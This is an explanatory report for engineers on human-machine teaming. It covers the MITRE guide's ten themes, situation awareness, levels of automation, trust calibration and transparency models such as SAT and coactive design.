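# Human-Machine Teaming Guidance for Engineers: Observability, Augmented Cognition and Trust in Autonomous Systems

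## What is human-machine teaming, and why do engineers need guidance on it?

Human-machine teaming is work in which people and automated systems depend on each other to finish a shared task. For example, a pilot shares an aircraft with software that can take the controls, an army planner works out a supply route with a program that proposes alternatives, or one operator searches a disaster area with a fleet of drones. It is also called "human-autonomy teaming" or "human-AI teaming." The subject is part of human factors engineering, which fits equipment to the abilities of its users.

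*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) provides the fullest advice for engineers who build such systems. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, published the guide, and one of its six authors worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The guide assumes familiarity with vocabulary that human factors researchers developed over several decades.

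### Automation, autonomy and teams

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), defined automation as a machine, usually a computer, performing a function that a person used to perform. By that definition, what counts as automation changes over time. Few people now think of an elevator without an attendant as automation, for example.

Autonomy is harder to define. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review for the US Air Force, reserves the word for systems that can respond to situations their designers neither programmed nor anticipated. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, treat autonomy as a higher level of automation, at which the machine determines its own actions and runs without human intervention. A system can run alone without being able to handle the unforeseen. A thermostat, for example, works for years without anyone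 touching it, but it handles nothing its designer did not foresee. McDermott and colleagues use "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably and invite engineers to use whichever term suits their system.

The National Academies start from an older definition of a human team as two or more people with assigned roles who interact and depend on one another to pursue a common goal. They define a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Specialists dispute whether a machine should be called a teammate, but the basic concepts require only that the people and machines depend on one another.

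A search for earthquake survivors shows how interdependence changes an operator's job. Someone who flies a single drone by hand is using a tool, and knows what the drone is doing because it turns when they move the stick. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, a 2025 paper, describes one operator supervising a whole fleet. The operator assigns drones to parts of the search area, and their cameras take pictures in quick succession. When the software detects a possible survivor, it sends the operator the sighting with a confidence score, and the operator has to approve it. The operator also receives alerts when drones malfunction, and may have to move drones when new information makes one district a more likely place to find survivors.

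In supervisory control, a person sets goals, checks that the work is going normally, diagnoses trouble and steps in when necessary, while the machine handles moment-to-moment control. When one person supervises several drones, a drone may have changed course, lost a sensor or missed a street since the operator last looked at it. The operator therefore has to find out things that the pilot of a single drone would already know.

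### Situation awareness and workload

Researchers call that knowledge situation awareness and divide it into three levels. At level 1, the operator perceives the relevant facts, for instance that drone 4 has a fifth of its battery left. At level 2, the operator understands what the facts mean, in this case that drone 4 cannot finish its sector. At level 3, the operator projects what will happen next, such as that sector going unsearched in ten minutes unless another drone takes over. An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. A screen full of accurate battery readings makes the level 1 facts available, but does not ensure that the operator notices them, understands them or sees what will follow.

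Workload is the mental demand a task places on its operator. The US Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) warns that doing many complex tasks in a short time can cause cognitive overload and safety hazards, and that people who must combine data from several sources at once risk losing situation awareness. Drone fleets easily create these conditions. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for supervising drones, reports that as a fleet grows, the operator must keep switching between individual aircraft and the whole mission. Many existing interfaces make this harder by scattering information over separate camera feeds, instrument panels and flat maps.

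Fan-out is an estimate of how many drones one person can control. In its simplest version, it is the time a drone spends doing useful work (activity time) divided by the time it needs the operator's attention (interaction time). If each drone stays useful for 60 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can control about six. This is probably optimistic, because it leaves out the time the operator needs to rebuild situation awareness by recalling what a drone was doing before giving it a sensible order.

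### Levels of automation and the out-of-the-loop problem

The obvious remedy for overload is to give the machine more work. The level of automation is how much control or authority the machine has over a task. At a low level, the search software might only collect pictures. At a middle level, it flags likely survivors and waits for approval. At a high level, it flags and confirms survivors and sends rescuers without human approval. The best-known scale, Sheridan and Verplank's from 1978, has ten levels. Later schemes assign a separate level to each stage of the work, so a designer can heavily automate information gathering while leaving the choice of action mostly to people.

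Bradshaw, Dekker, Woods and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, have criticized these scales. Between them, they object that the scales lack scientific grounding, fix the division of labor in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Kaber and Endsley replied that levels can change while a system is running, and that anyone who automates part of a task has to make the choices the scales describe. The National Academies committee judged the objections refuted, though Endsley chaired that committee. Kaber and Endsley do seem right about the design choices. The objection about interchangeable parts is harder to dismiss, because a machine that takes over part of a job also changes the part that remains.

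Automation often leaves people with the job of monitoring, which they do badly. People who only monitor an automated system are slower to notice a problem and slower to understand it once they have noticed it. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The National Academies attribute it to low situation awareness, which arises because vigilance fades, trust in the system grows, automated systems often give poor feedback about what they are doing, and people engage less with a task when the machine leaves them little to do. Staff also turn their attention to other work, since organizations buy automation to free them for it.

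In July 2017 military researchers evaluated Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for commanding several kinds of unmanned vehicle at once. McDermott and colleagues report that a vehicle whose sensors had failed carried on with its task until the operator recognized the problem and adjusted the plan. Recovery therefore depended on the operator's ability to notice problems, which monitoring weakens. This observation came from asking users and developers about the design, so it includes no measurement of the delay.

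Making the machine more reliable does not remove the difficulty and may make it worse. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge pointed out that advanced automation leaves people to handle the hardest moments while taking away the practice they need to prepare for them. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) called a related pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves joint performance when all goes well, but it also makes people more dependent on it, so performance may suffer more when it fails.

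In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber used a simulated control task to explore whether an intermediate level of automation could keep people alert. The National Academies reviewed later research and found that intermediate levels give people better situation awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problem of being out of the loop. Which part of the work the machine does matters more. Software that gathers and combines information is the least likely to leave people out of the loop, and software that runs an entire function, from collecting data to taking action, is the most likely.

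### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Whether an operator checks the machine's work depends partly on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the operator does with the machine's output. An overloaded operator who doesn't much trust the software may still approve every suspected survivor because there is no time to look. Another may trust the software and still examine every picture because a life depends on it. Parasuraman and Riley found that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and individuals differ so much that use is hard to predict. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how people will behave.

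Parasuraman and Riley also supplied the standard names for the ways reliance goes wrong, misuse and disuse. They define use as the operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or relying on it too little. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

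False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when the event to be detected is rare. Suppose that one picture in a thousand shows a survivor, and that the search software flags 99 percent of those pictures and 2 percent of the others. In 10,000 pictures, it will flag about 10 with a survivor and about 200 without one, so about 20 in every 21 alarms are false. An operator who starts to dismiss alarms because most are false will sooner or later dismiss a real one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more survivors. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often set such thresholds without considering how rare the event is.

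Their last category, abuse, is the responsibility of designers and managers rather than operators. It means automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If that is right, training operators to be more careful treats a symptom, and engineers should address the cause while they are still designing the system. Designers can aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand.

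### Why research findings seldom reach the contractor

The core ideas (situation awareness, levels of automation, the out-of-the-loop problem, trust, misuse and disuse) were published well before 2016. But a finding has to become a system requirement to influence a military system. A system requirement is a statement of what a system must do, usually in the form "the system shall", and a good one is specific enough for a tester to check.

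The wording matters because the organization that buys a large system rarely designs it. On American railroads, the vendor designs the equipment, and the railroad influences the design through "shall" statements in its procurement documents, as Melnik, Roth and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Acquisition Approach to Adopting Human Systems Integration in the Railroad Industry*. Defense purchasing also relies on "shall" statements. *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), from the engineering standards body SAE, uses numbered "shall" statements to list what contractors on US defense programs must do about human users. The Air Force Human Systems Integration Office's *Human Systems Integration (HSI) Requirements Pocket Guide* is meant to help officials write human requirements without ambiguity.

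Contractors have no obligation to follow a journal article on the out-of-the-loop problem. Nobody tests the finished product against it, and when money or time runs short, the items in the contract take priority. The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2022 that programs often fail to address human considerations adequately during design, and asked its specialists for "concise, verifiable" requirements. It also says that cognitive requirements usually take the form of response times. These are easy to verify, but an operator can meet a two-second limit while completely misreading the situation.

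Adding the word "shall" to a vague idea does not make it useful. "The system shall be transparent," for example, would bind a contractor to almost nothing. Melnik and colleagues caution that human factors standards tend to be too vague when written to apply everywhere and too rigid when written for consistency.

### How the MITRE guide began

The work behind the MITRE guide began as an attempt to close this gap. MITRE researchers and a colleague from the Air Force Research Laboratory reviewed the applied literature in 2016 and 2017 and presented their first results at a conference on decision making in Bath, England. Their paper, *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017), argued that program managers, systems engineers and developers were generally unfamiliar with research on human-automation interaction and had no systematic process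 for applying it. It also argued that users and designers talked about "transparency" without knowing what it meant as a design requirement. According to the paper, this led to brittle systems, badly calibrated trust and users who would not accept the product. The paper offered no survey of programs to support this diagnosis, which seems to rest on the researchers' own experience of military acquisition, although the Defense Department's admission five years later is consistent with it.

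They screened 76 papers, on subjects from flight-deck automation to human-robot teams, to find those most likely to yield citable guidance. They summarized 39 of them, looked for common ideas, sorted the advice into ten themes such as observability and directability, and rewrote it as requirements. Each requirement had a number linking it to the research that inspired it. It also had a note stating its purpose, so that engineers could preserve that purpose when they reworded the requirement for their own system.

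In one example, McDermott and colleagues start with the general requirement that the automation shall let a human enter information that its algorithms did not initially take into account. For a planning tool that estimates fuel and battery use, they reworded this to require that a logistician or commander be able to enter what they know about troop speed, given expected casualties and the weight of supplies, and that the tool use it in calculating fuel. The general requirement is too vague to test, but a tester can check the reworded one by entering a different speed and seeing whether the fuel estimate changes.

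The full guide followed in December 2018, with instructions for interviewing experts and adapting the requirements. Its main evidence is limited because, at the start of the project, the researchers selected papers for the guidance they could yield rather than the strength of their evidence. A "shall" statement may rest on a controlled experiment or on an experienced researcher's opinion, and the wording doesn't show which.

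## What does the MITRE guide recommend?

McDermott and colleagues sort their advice into ten themes, or "leverage points", containing about 140 general requirements for the automation and 23 recommendations for the designer. The requirements are spread unevenly, with more than 30 for common ground and six for predictability.

The table defines each theme and paraphrases one item of advice from it.

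| Category | Theme | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Observability | Operators can see what the machine is doing, how far it has got and how it reached its recommendations | Notify the operator when the level of automation changes, because responsibilities may change too |
| Transparency | Predictability | Operators can anticipate the machine's intentions and actions, and how the situation will develop | Show which actions the automation can and cannot take toward a goal |
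| Augmented cognition | Directing attention | The machine alerts people to critical problems, cues and warnings | Give the alert early enough for the operator to intervene effectively |
| Augmented cognition | Exploring the solution space | People and machine generate and compare different ways to respond | Produce several plans that differ in ways that matter to the operation |
| Augmented cognition | Adaptability | People and machine can recognize an unexpected situation and adjust to it | Have more than one way to recover from the same problem |
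| Coordination | Directability | People can redirect, stop or override the machine | Let the operator take partial or full manual control |
| Coordination | Calibrated trust | Operators know when to rely on the machine, and how much | Show where the automation is reliable, where it needs closer oversight and where its performance is unacceptable |
| Coordination | Common ground | People and machine share goals, assumptions and intentions, and keep them up to date | Tell the operator when the automation's abilities do not match the task |
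| Design specifics | Information presentation | Displays are simple and make the meaning of the data clear | Combine information from several sources into one coherent picture |
| Design specifics | Design process | Designers involve users and test their designs in realistic scenarios | Document the reasons for the design and make them available to users |

### The four categories

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) lists the categories as transparency, augmenting cognition, coordination and design specifics. Transparency covers what operators can see of the machine's present and future behavior. Augmenting cognition covers features that help people notice problems, solve them and adapt to surprises. These features are ordinary software, such as an alert or a tool for comparing plans, rather than brain interfaces or implants. Coordination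 covers how people redirect the machine, decide when to rely on it and keep their goals aligned with its goals.

Design specifics contains the two remaining themes, information presentation and design process. In the 2017 paper that preceded the guide, McDermott and colleagues explained that the other eight themes concern the content of a design, which varies with the job. For instance, an engineer has to ask drone operators what they need to observe, and their answers will not help much with a fuel-planning tool. The principles for laying out a display or running a design project change little from one field to another, so the researchers saw no need to interview experts about them. By 2018 they had partly changed their minds, and the guide includes interview questions on information presentation.

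Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, used the first eight themes to organize the software of Drone Response, a system for emergency missions with several drones. MAPE-K is a standard loop in which self-adjusting software monitors its surroundings, analyzes the data, plans a change and carries it out, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. The standard loop includes little about people, so they added a role for people at each stage. For calibrated trust, the software calculates how reliable its own decisions are and displays the result. For directability, it requests help from a person when its confidence is low. For adaptability, it can change the type and frequency of its alerts if the operator responds more slowly. These examples show that engineers can build a design around the themes, but not whether operators do better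 with it.

Mavridou and colleagues sorted the same advice differently. They collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, including the MITRE guide, and grouped them into six categories. They put the manual override, which the guide lists under directability, under safety. They put a requirement about letting users enter informal priorities, which the guide lists under adaptability, under information sharing. Both choices are reasonable. For example, an operator may use an override to redirect a drone that has gone to the wrong street, or to stop one that is about to hit someone. The themes are probably most useful as a checklist for finding gaps, and a requirement's theme matters little for that purpose.

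Mavridou's team chose a NASA standard over the MITRE guide as the basis for their own scheme. The standard's categories describe specific interactions, such as notifying an operator that a robot has changed mode, while the MITRE requirements are generic. McDermott's team deliberately wrote them that way to cover everything from autonomous vehicles to digital assistants.

### How the themes depend on one another

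McDermott and colleagues studied interviews from two fields of work and drew a diagram of how the themes relate, with thicker lines for stronger relationships. They do not explain how they measured strength. Their method lets one interview statement count toward two or three themes, so some of the overlap between themes may come from the method.

Calibrated trust depends on observability because operators can judge when to rely on a machine only if they can see what it is doing and trying to achieve. One of the guide's examples is a targeting system that is 99 percent accurate over land but misses 22 percent of targets over water. If it misses 1 percent over land and half of all targets are over water, its overall miss rate is 11.5 percent. An operator who knows only that average will probably check the land results too much and the water results too little, while one who sees both figures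 can concentrate on the water results.

Observability and calibrated trust overlap so much that they are hard to separate. Eight of the eleven requirements under calibrated trust are for the automation to provide information, such as its sources, its assumptions or the time of its last update. Any of these eight could equally belong under observability.

Observability gives the person information about the machine. Common ground also requires giving the machine the person's goals, assumptions and priorities, and trust depends on this two-way exchange as well. For example, a planning tool might find the fastest supply route when the commander now cares most about avoiding detection. Even if the calculation is flawless, the commander should not rely on it until the tool has been given the new priority.

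The machine's part of common ground, its understanding of the people it works with, is harder to specify. Several requirements state that the automation shall "understand" its users' goals or roles. A tester can easily check whether software has stored a goal the operator typed in, but will find it much harder to check whether it has correctly inferred an unstated goal. The machine's understanding of people also gets less attention. Of the 361 requirements Mavridou and colleagues collected, only five concerned information about the human's status and nine concerned monitoring human performance. All five specialists they interviewed thought such monitoring was essential but difficult, especially when it involves what a person understands or intends.

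A single feature often combines predictability, directing attention and information presentation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Before it does, chevrons on the pilot's display move closer together, and the pull-up starts when their tips touch. The chevrons attract the pilot's attention and show what the system will do next and how much time is left, without a number to read. McDermott and colleagues use them as an example of observability in one place and of directing attention in another.

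The MITRE guide advises engineers who find one theme relevant to look at the themes most closely related to it. This seems sensible, particularly for a project that has time for only a few themes. A team that chose directability alone, for example, could build an excellent override that operators never use because they can't tell that the machine has gone wrong.

### How strong is the evidence?

McDermott and colleagues describe their requirements as evidence-based, but they do not grade the strength of the research they cite. For the requirement that automation be dependable, they cite a meta-analysis by Schaefer and colleagues (2014) of research on what influences trust in automation. For the requirement to minimize the use of multiple windows or screens, they cite Yanco, Drury and Scholtz (2004), who analyzed how people and robots interacted at a robotics competition. An engineer who can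 meet only some of the requirements would have to read the sources to learn which are best supported.

Some of the advice relies heavily on one source. Seven of the nine requirements for exploring the solution space cite the same 2016 chapter on planning systems by Roth and colleagues. About 20 items across the guide cite *Aviation Automation* (1997) by Charles Billings. Citing this book does not establish that lessons from aviation apply to ground robots and planning tools, though they may well apply.

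Five requirements have no citation, and four of these concern calibrated trust. They include the requirements that automation show how it made its calculations and state the assumptions behind them. Similar requirements under observability have citations, so the omissions may be an oversight rather than a lack of support.

The evidence is also old, as the newest research behind any of the requirements dates from 2016. MITRE's web page for the guide by McDermott and colleagues mentions no revision or successor, and Mavridou's team was still working with the original framework in 2026.

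More recent advice has had more testing with practitioners. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, reviewed 120 articles and derived 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb, which they revised twice after feedback from practitioners. Eight practitioners first used the heuristics to evaluate five designs. Another 13 then each rated two technologies on every heuristic, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), gave their reasons and commented on the wording. These tests provide good evidence about whether designers can understand and apply the advice, but no evidence that operators perform better with a technology that scores well.

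### Requirements that conflict

McDermott and colleagues warn that their requirements may contradict one another, because they do not intend any single system to meet them all. This only partly explains the contradictions, since some of the conflicting requirements could easily apply to the same system.

The guide says automation must match the operator's expectations "under all circumstances", but must also sense the demand on the operator and adjust its actions. In one of its examples, the weather changes suddenly and an operator has to replan eight drone missions at once. A digital assistant detects the load and notifies the operator that it will start calculating new routes. The notice makes the change less surprising, but it also takes some of the operator's attention when there is little to spare.

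The alert requirements also conflict. One requires an alert whenever behavior deviates from normal, and another requires as few false alarms as possible, but lowering the alert threshold to catch more deviations also produces more false alarms. The conflict over final authority is even plainer, because one recommendation always keeps the automation subordinate to the operator, while another gives the automation final authority over some time-critical decisions.

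The guide has no rule for deciding which requirement should take priority when two conflict. Engineers have to work that out for each system, partly by interviewing the people who do the job.

### Information presentation

The guide's central advice on presenting information is to integrate data before displaying it, so that operators do not have to do the calculations themselves. For example, a drone might have 20 percent of its battery left, use 2 percent a minute and need 14 minutes to finish its sector and return. A simple gauge shows only the 20 percent, so the operator has to remember or look up the other two figures and calculate that the drone will run out of power four minutes too soon. An integrated display shows the four-minute shortfall directly. McDermott and colleagues consider this especially important under time pressure, when operators need to scan a display quickly for anything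 unusual.

An operator who sees a battery gauge, a map and a timetable side by side still has to combine them, so integration means more than putting everything on one screen.

Data also need context. In one of the guide's examples, a weather display shows the humidity trend so that the user can compare the current reading with earlier ones and see how fast it is changing. A display for a mobile robot should show where the robot has been so that the operator does not have to remember its path. Jalaeian and colleagues describe a marathon runner in a hospital whose resting heart rate may be low enough to set off an alarm constantly. Anyone who can see the runner's normal rate can tell that the alarm threshold is wrong for this patient.

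They also distinguish between simple and complex situations, which the MITRE guide does not. For simple, fairly certain situations, they recommend numbers, icons and displays that appear only under specific conditions. For complex, uncertain ones, they recommend graphs and displays that are always visible. The distinction matters because a pop-up can appear only under conditions that its designer anticipated.

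Integration can hide errors. If a headwind drains the drone's battery faster and the software does not allow for wind, the four-minute figure will be wrong, and the operator may not see the raw data that would reveal the mistake. The requirements under calibrated trust partly address this by giving operators access to sources and assumptions. For example, a planning system might let them open a calculation to see how much weight each factor received. This keeps the main display simple, but it helps only operators who already suspect a problem and have time to look.

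### Design process

The advice on design process covers what designers should do, so much of it cannot be checked by testing the finished product. One recommendation, taken from Lee and See, is to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. McDermott and colleagues give the example of an automatic landing system certified only for crosswinds of up to 10 knots. The design itself should make clear to pilots that they must not rely on the system in stronger winds. A designer who aimed only to increase trust would have a reason to make that limit less prominent.

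The guide also recommends that designers weigh the tradeoffs before automating a task, rather than automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest. To address the out-of-the-loop problem, designers should give operators meaningful and relevant work at every level of automation. But the guide doesn't explain how to tell meaningful work from tasks a designer has invented to keep operators busy.

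Following Dekker and Woods (2002), the guide also recommends treating a design as a hypothesis about how technology will affect people's thinking and collaboration. New automation changes the way people work, so designers cannot be sure in advance how useful it will be. For example, a team might expect automatic detection of survivors to free drone operators to plan better search routes, but find in trials that operators spend the saved time checking false alarms. The team should then revise the design or abandon the idea.

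This fits poorly with a contract that fixes the "shall" statements before anyone has used the system, and better with development in short cycles. Dominguez, McDermott and Brown (2020), in *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming*, describe an Army project to help planning staff compare possible courses of action in battle. They turned the guide's four headings on design process into principles: appropriate trust and reliance, appropriate automation, support for the operator's awareness, work and goals, and a clear design philosophy. Systems engineers check planned features against these principles before the development team schedules its next round of work. When Dominguez and colleagues presented the project in October 2020, they had not yet tested their hypothesis about how AI could help planners. They still had to evaluate a working system, and planned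 to use a separate toolkit to assess calibrated trust.

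## How are transparency features classified?

A system is transparent to the degree that its user can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Many features can help, from a progress bar to a full account of how the software compared its options, and no screen has room for all of them. Designers classify the features to choose among them and notice what they have left out.

McDermott and colleagues divide transparency into observability, which is mostly about the present, and predictability, which is mostly about the future. The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, from the US Army Research Laboratory, separates what a machine is doing from why it is doing it and what it predicts will happen. Coactive design, a method from robotics, starts from what people and machines need from each other. The same feature can fall into different classes under different schemes,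 and the choice of scheme can change what a designer builds.

### What the MITRE guide asks the machine to show

McDermott and colleagues list 14 requirements under observability, in three groups, and another six under predictability.

| Group | Number of requirements | What the machine has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Observability: system reliability | 3 | How reliable it is and what affects its reliability; why it made an error; how well it has performed in particular contexts |
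| Observability: what the automation is doing | 6 | Its goals, status, actions, progress, processes, difficulties and responsibilities; the context of its actions; its current performance; changes in the level of automation; how its activities may evolve; intermediate results |
| Observability: intentions | 5 | Its status; its intentions; the changes it makes as it adapts; what it is capable of in different situations; its projections of future states and their uncertainty |
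| Predictability | 6 | Its goals, abilities and limitations; which actions it can and cannot accomplish toward a goal; its states, actions and intentions, prominently enough to draw attention |

Only three of the six predictability requirements call for information. The other three require the machine to behave as the operator expects, be consistent and effective, and predict what its human teammates will do.

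One of the guide's examples for the reliability group is a targeting system that is 98 percent accurate in dry weather and 93 percent accurate in rain, so its error rate is three and a half times as high in rain (7 percent against 2 percent). In another example, software has trouble picking out targets against blue-grey water, and McDermott and colleagues think operators should learn this when they start using the software.

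An autonomous telescope illustrates the requirements that cover what the automation is doing. As the telescope starts to close its dome, it notifies the user that it is doing so because of high wind, which it predicts will continue. Without the reason, an astronomer might suspect a fault and waste time looking for it.

The evaluation of Advanced IMPACT, the prototype for commanding several unmanned vehicles, found both good and bad observability. When an operator called a "play" (a ready-made plan for a group of vehicles), a green progress bar showed how far the software had got, with a description such as "retrieving routes". But when the system started a play by itself, the play appeared in the list of active plays and the operator had to investigate why it had started.

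The guide illustrates the intentions group with an example from an Army planning tool. A planner wants the tool to project how much fuel a unit will use, and to state how uncertain the projection is, so that the planner can arrange resupply.

### Do the classes overlap?

The fuel projection is an odd example of an intention, because the tool is estimating how much fuel the unit will use, not aiming for that amount. McDermott and colleagues put the projection under observability, but it belongs under predictability if observability is about the present and predictability is about the future.

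The guide also describes the relationship between observability and predictability inconsistently. Its opening chapter calls predictability an "extension" of observability that looks forward, while the chapter containing the requirements calls it a "subset" of observability. A contract that asks only for observability covers the machine's future actions if predictability is a subset, but need not if it is an extension. An engineer who uses the terms in a contract would have to say which meaning applies.

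Predictability cannot be a subset of observability if it includes consistent behavior, because a machine can behave consistently without showing anything, as an old elevator with no display does. It also cannot be a purely forward-looking extension of observability, because observability already includes requirements about the future. One is that the automation show how its activities may evolve, which McDermott and colleagues illustrate with the converging chevrons of the ground collision avoidance system. Goals appear under both themes, and status appears in two of the three observability groups.

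The guide also uses "predictability" to mean both the operator's ability to anticipate the machine and the machine's ability to anticipate the world. In its advice on sorting interview notes, the example of predictability is a planner who wants to know what weapons the enemy will use and where. Such a forecast may be valuable, but it reveals little about the machine that makes it. Engineers should probably keep the two meanings separate because they have to test them differently, checking a forecast against what the enemy does and a statement of the machine's intent against what the machine does.

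Information about reliability also appears under two themes. The notice about dry weather and rain is under observability, but the similar one about land and water is under calibrated trust. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge the overlap with cross-references. One planner asked to know whether position data came from a military or a commercial GPS source, and they mark this request as belonging to both themes.

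Such overlap does little harm in a checklist, but it can cause trouble when a project divides the work. If one group is responsible for observability and another for calibrated trust, they may build two reliability displays that use different figures, or each may assume the other is building one.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues distinguished observability from predictability more clearly when they applied the themes to their emergency drones. They used observability for the progress of the task and predictability for future intentions, states and activities. They also extended observability to cover what the people on the team are doing, which the original definition leaves out.

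### The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposes a scheme built around the questions an operator might ask. It defines the transparency of an agent (software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence) as how well its interface helps the operator understand the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

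The model has three levels, which correspond to the three levels of situation awareness:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, including its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is why, including its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, including the predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty of its projections.

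If a drone left its sector during the search for earthquake survivors, a level 1 message would tell the operator that the drone is returning to recharge. A level 2 message would add that its battery is too low to finish the sector, and a level 3 message would add how long the sector will probably go unsearched.

Besides situation awareness, Chen and colleagues drew on a computer science framework that describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions, and on John Lee's research on trust. Lee argued that operators should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance, and the history of all three.

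The levels of the SAT model are "simply different aspects" of transparency and, unlike the levels of situation awareness, are not cumulative. A display can leave one out. For example, an operator in a hurry might need to know only what the agent proposes and what will probably result, not the reasons.

Chen and colleagues also suggest how to display each kind of information. At level 1, a map can show a proposed route as a dashed line that becomes solid when the operator confirms it. At level 2, larger icons can mark the vehicles that would arrive soonest, and the opacity of an icon can show how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the software passed over the nearest vehicle, which it may have done because that vehicle lacks the right equipment. At level 3, a margin around a projected path can widen where the outcome is less certain.

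The SAT model separates actions from reasons, but the MITRE guide groups them together. In the guide, a message about closing the dome and an explanation of why it is closing both fall under what the automation is doing. Designers can therefore easily include the action and forget the reason, as seems to have happened with the plays that Advanced IMPACT started by itself.

The levels also overlap. Chen and colleagues put the history of past performance in both level 2 and level 3, which is defensible because a record can serve two purposes. If a drone avoids a street because it lost its signal there last week, the record explains its choice. If the operator uses the same record to judge whether the drone will get through today, it supports a projection. The classification depends on how the operator uses the information, so a designer cannot always determine the level from the screen alone.

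Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the model. In 2014 it was part of level 3, because projections depend on things nobody knows for sure. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), one experiment with a planning agent followed this arrangement, while a replication displayed uncertainty separately from the other projections. A third experiment used the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers. Its display put auras around icons to show uncertainty in what the robot perceived. That uncertainty is about the present, so it doesn't fit level 3. It seems better to treat uncertainty as a possible property of information at any level. For example, a drone's position, battery reading and estimated return time can all be uncertain.

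In all three experiments, researchers added the levels one after another, so nobody saw projections without also seeing reasons. Experiments designed this way can't show whether an operator in a hurry would do just as well without the reasons (level 2).

The 2018 paper also made the model "dynamic" by letting information flow from the person to the machine and letting each level affect the others. For example, a vehicle that chooses to drive to a tree rather than a sign will predict that it will reach the tree. If it meets an obstacle, its prediction changes, which may lead it to choose a new plan for new reasons. A display has to update all three levels together, because an operator who sees the new plan next to the old reasons may be worse off than one who sees no reasons.

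### Coactive design

The MITRE guide and the SAT model both list things a machine could show. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) instead starts with the work and examines where people and machines depend on each other. It arrives at observability, predictability and directability, but defines them differently from McDermott and colleagues.

The basic concept is capacity, which means everything someone needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A robot that fetches a soda needs the refrigerator's location, the ability to open it, and enough battery for the trip. If it lacks any of these, it is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships that team members use to manage such dependencies.

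Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the job cannot go ahead without help. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs a partner for anything heavier. Others are "soft", meaning help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, such as telling a colleague that you are running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how well they manage soft dependencies, though they present this as an observation rather than a measured result.

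Solving one dependency may create another. A blind person may rely on a guide dog, but then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, software that flags possible survivors saves the drone operator from searching every picture, but the operator then needs a way to check and correct the flags. A designer who lists only the original tasks would miss this new one.

Johnson and colleagues argue that managing these relationships requires three things:

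- **Observability:** each member of the team can see the relevant parts of the others' status, and what they know about the team, the task and the environment.
- **Predictability:** each member's actions are predictable enough for the others to rely on them when planning their own.
- **Directability:** each member can influence what the others do, and the others can influence them in return.

All three apply in both directions, so the robot also has to be able to observe, predict and direct the person. Directability includes suggestions and warnings as well as orders, since a warning is information that someone provides to change what another person does. McDermott and colleagues would put a warning under directing attention.

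The method uses a table with a row for each capacity that a task requires. The designer colors the cells to show how well each member of the team could do the work and how much each of the others could help. For instance, a robot that cannot always recognize a coffee mug gets yellow, which means it is less than perfectly reliable. A person who could help it recognize mugs also gets yellow, because their help would make the result more reliable. The designer can then work out what this help requires. The person probably needs to see the robot's camera image and its best guess, to be able to correct that guess, and to know when the robot will act on it.

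This ties each item on the display to something a person has to do and gives the designer a reason to leave things out. Johnson and colleagues say the aim is to provide enough of the three properties to support the relationships the team needs, not to maximize or minimize them. They warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

The drawback is that the designer needs to know the tasks, the team's abilities and the likely conditions in advance. The table has no rows for situations that nobody anticipated, which may be where transparency matters most. The general requirements in the MITRE guide are cruder, but some of them, such as showing the machine's difficulties, may help with problems the designer did not foresee.

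Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with their results in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three tasks with simulated robots. Competition results can show that a method is workable, but its effect is hard to separate from the skill of the people using it.

### What counts as transparency?

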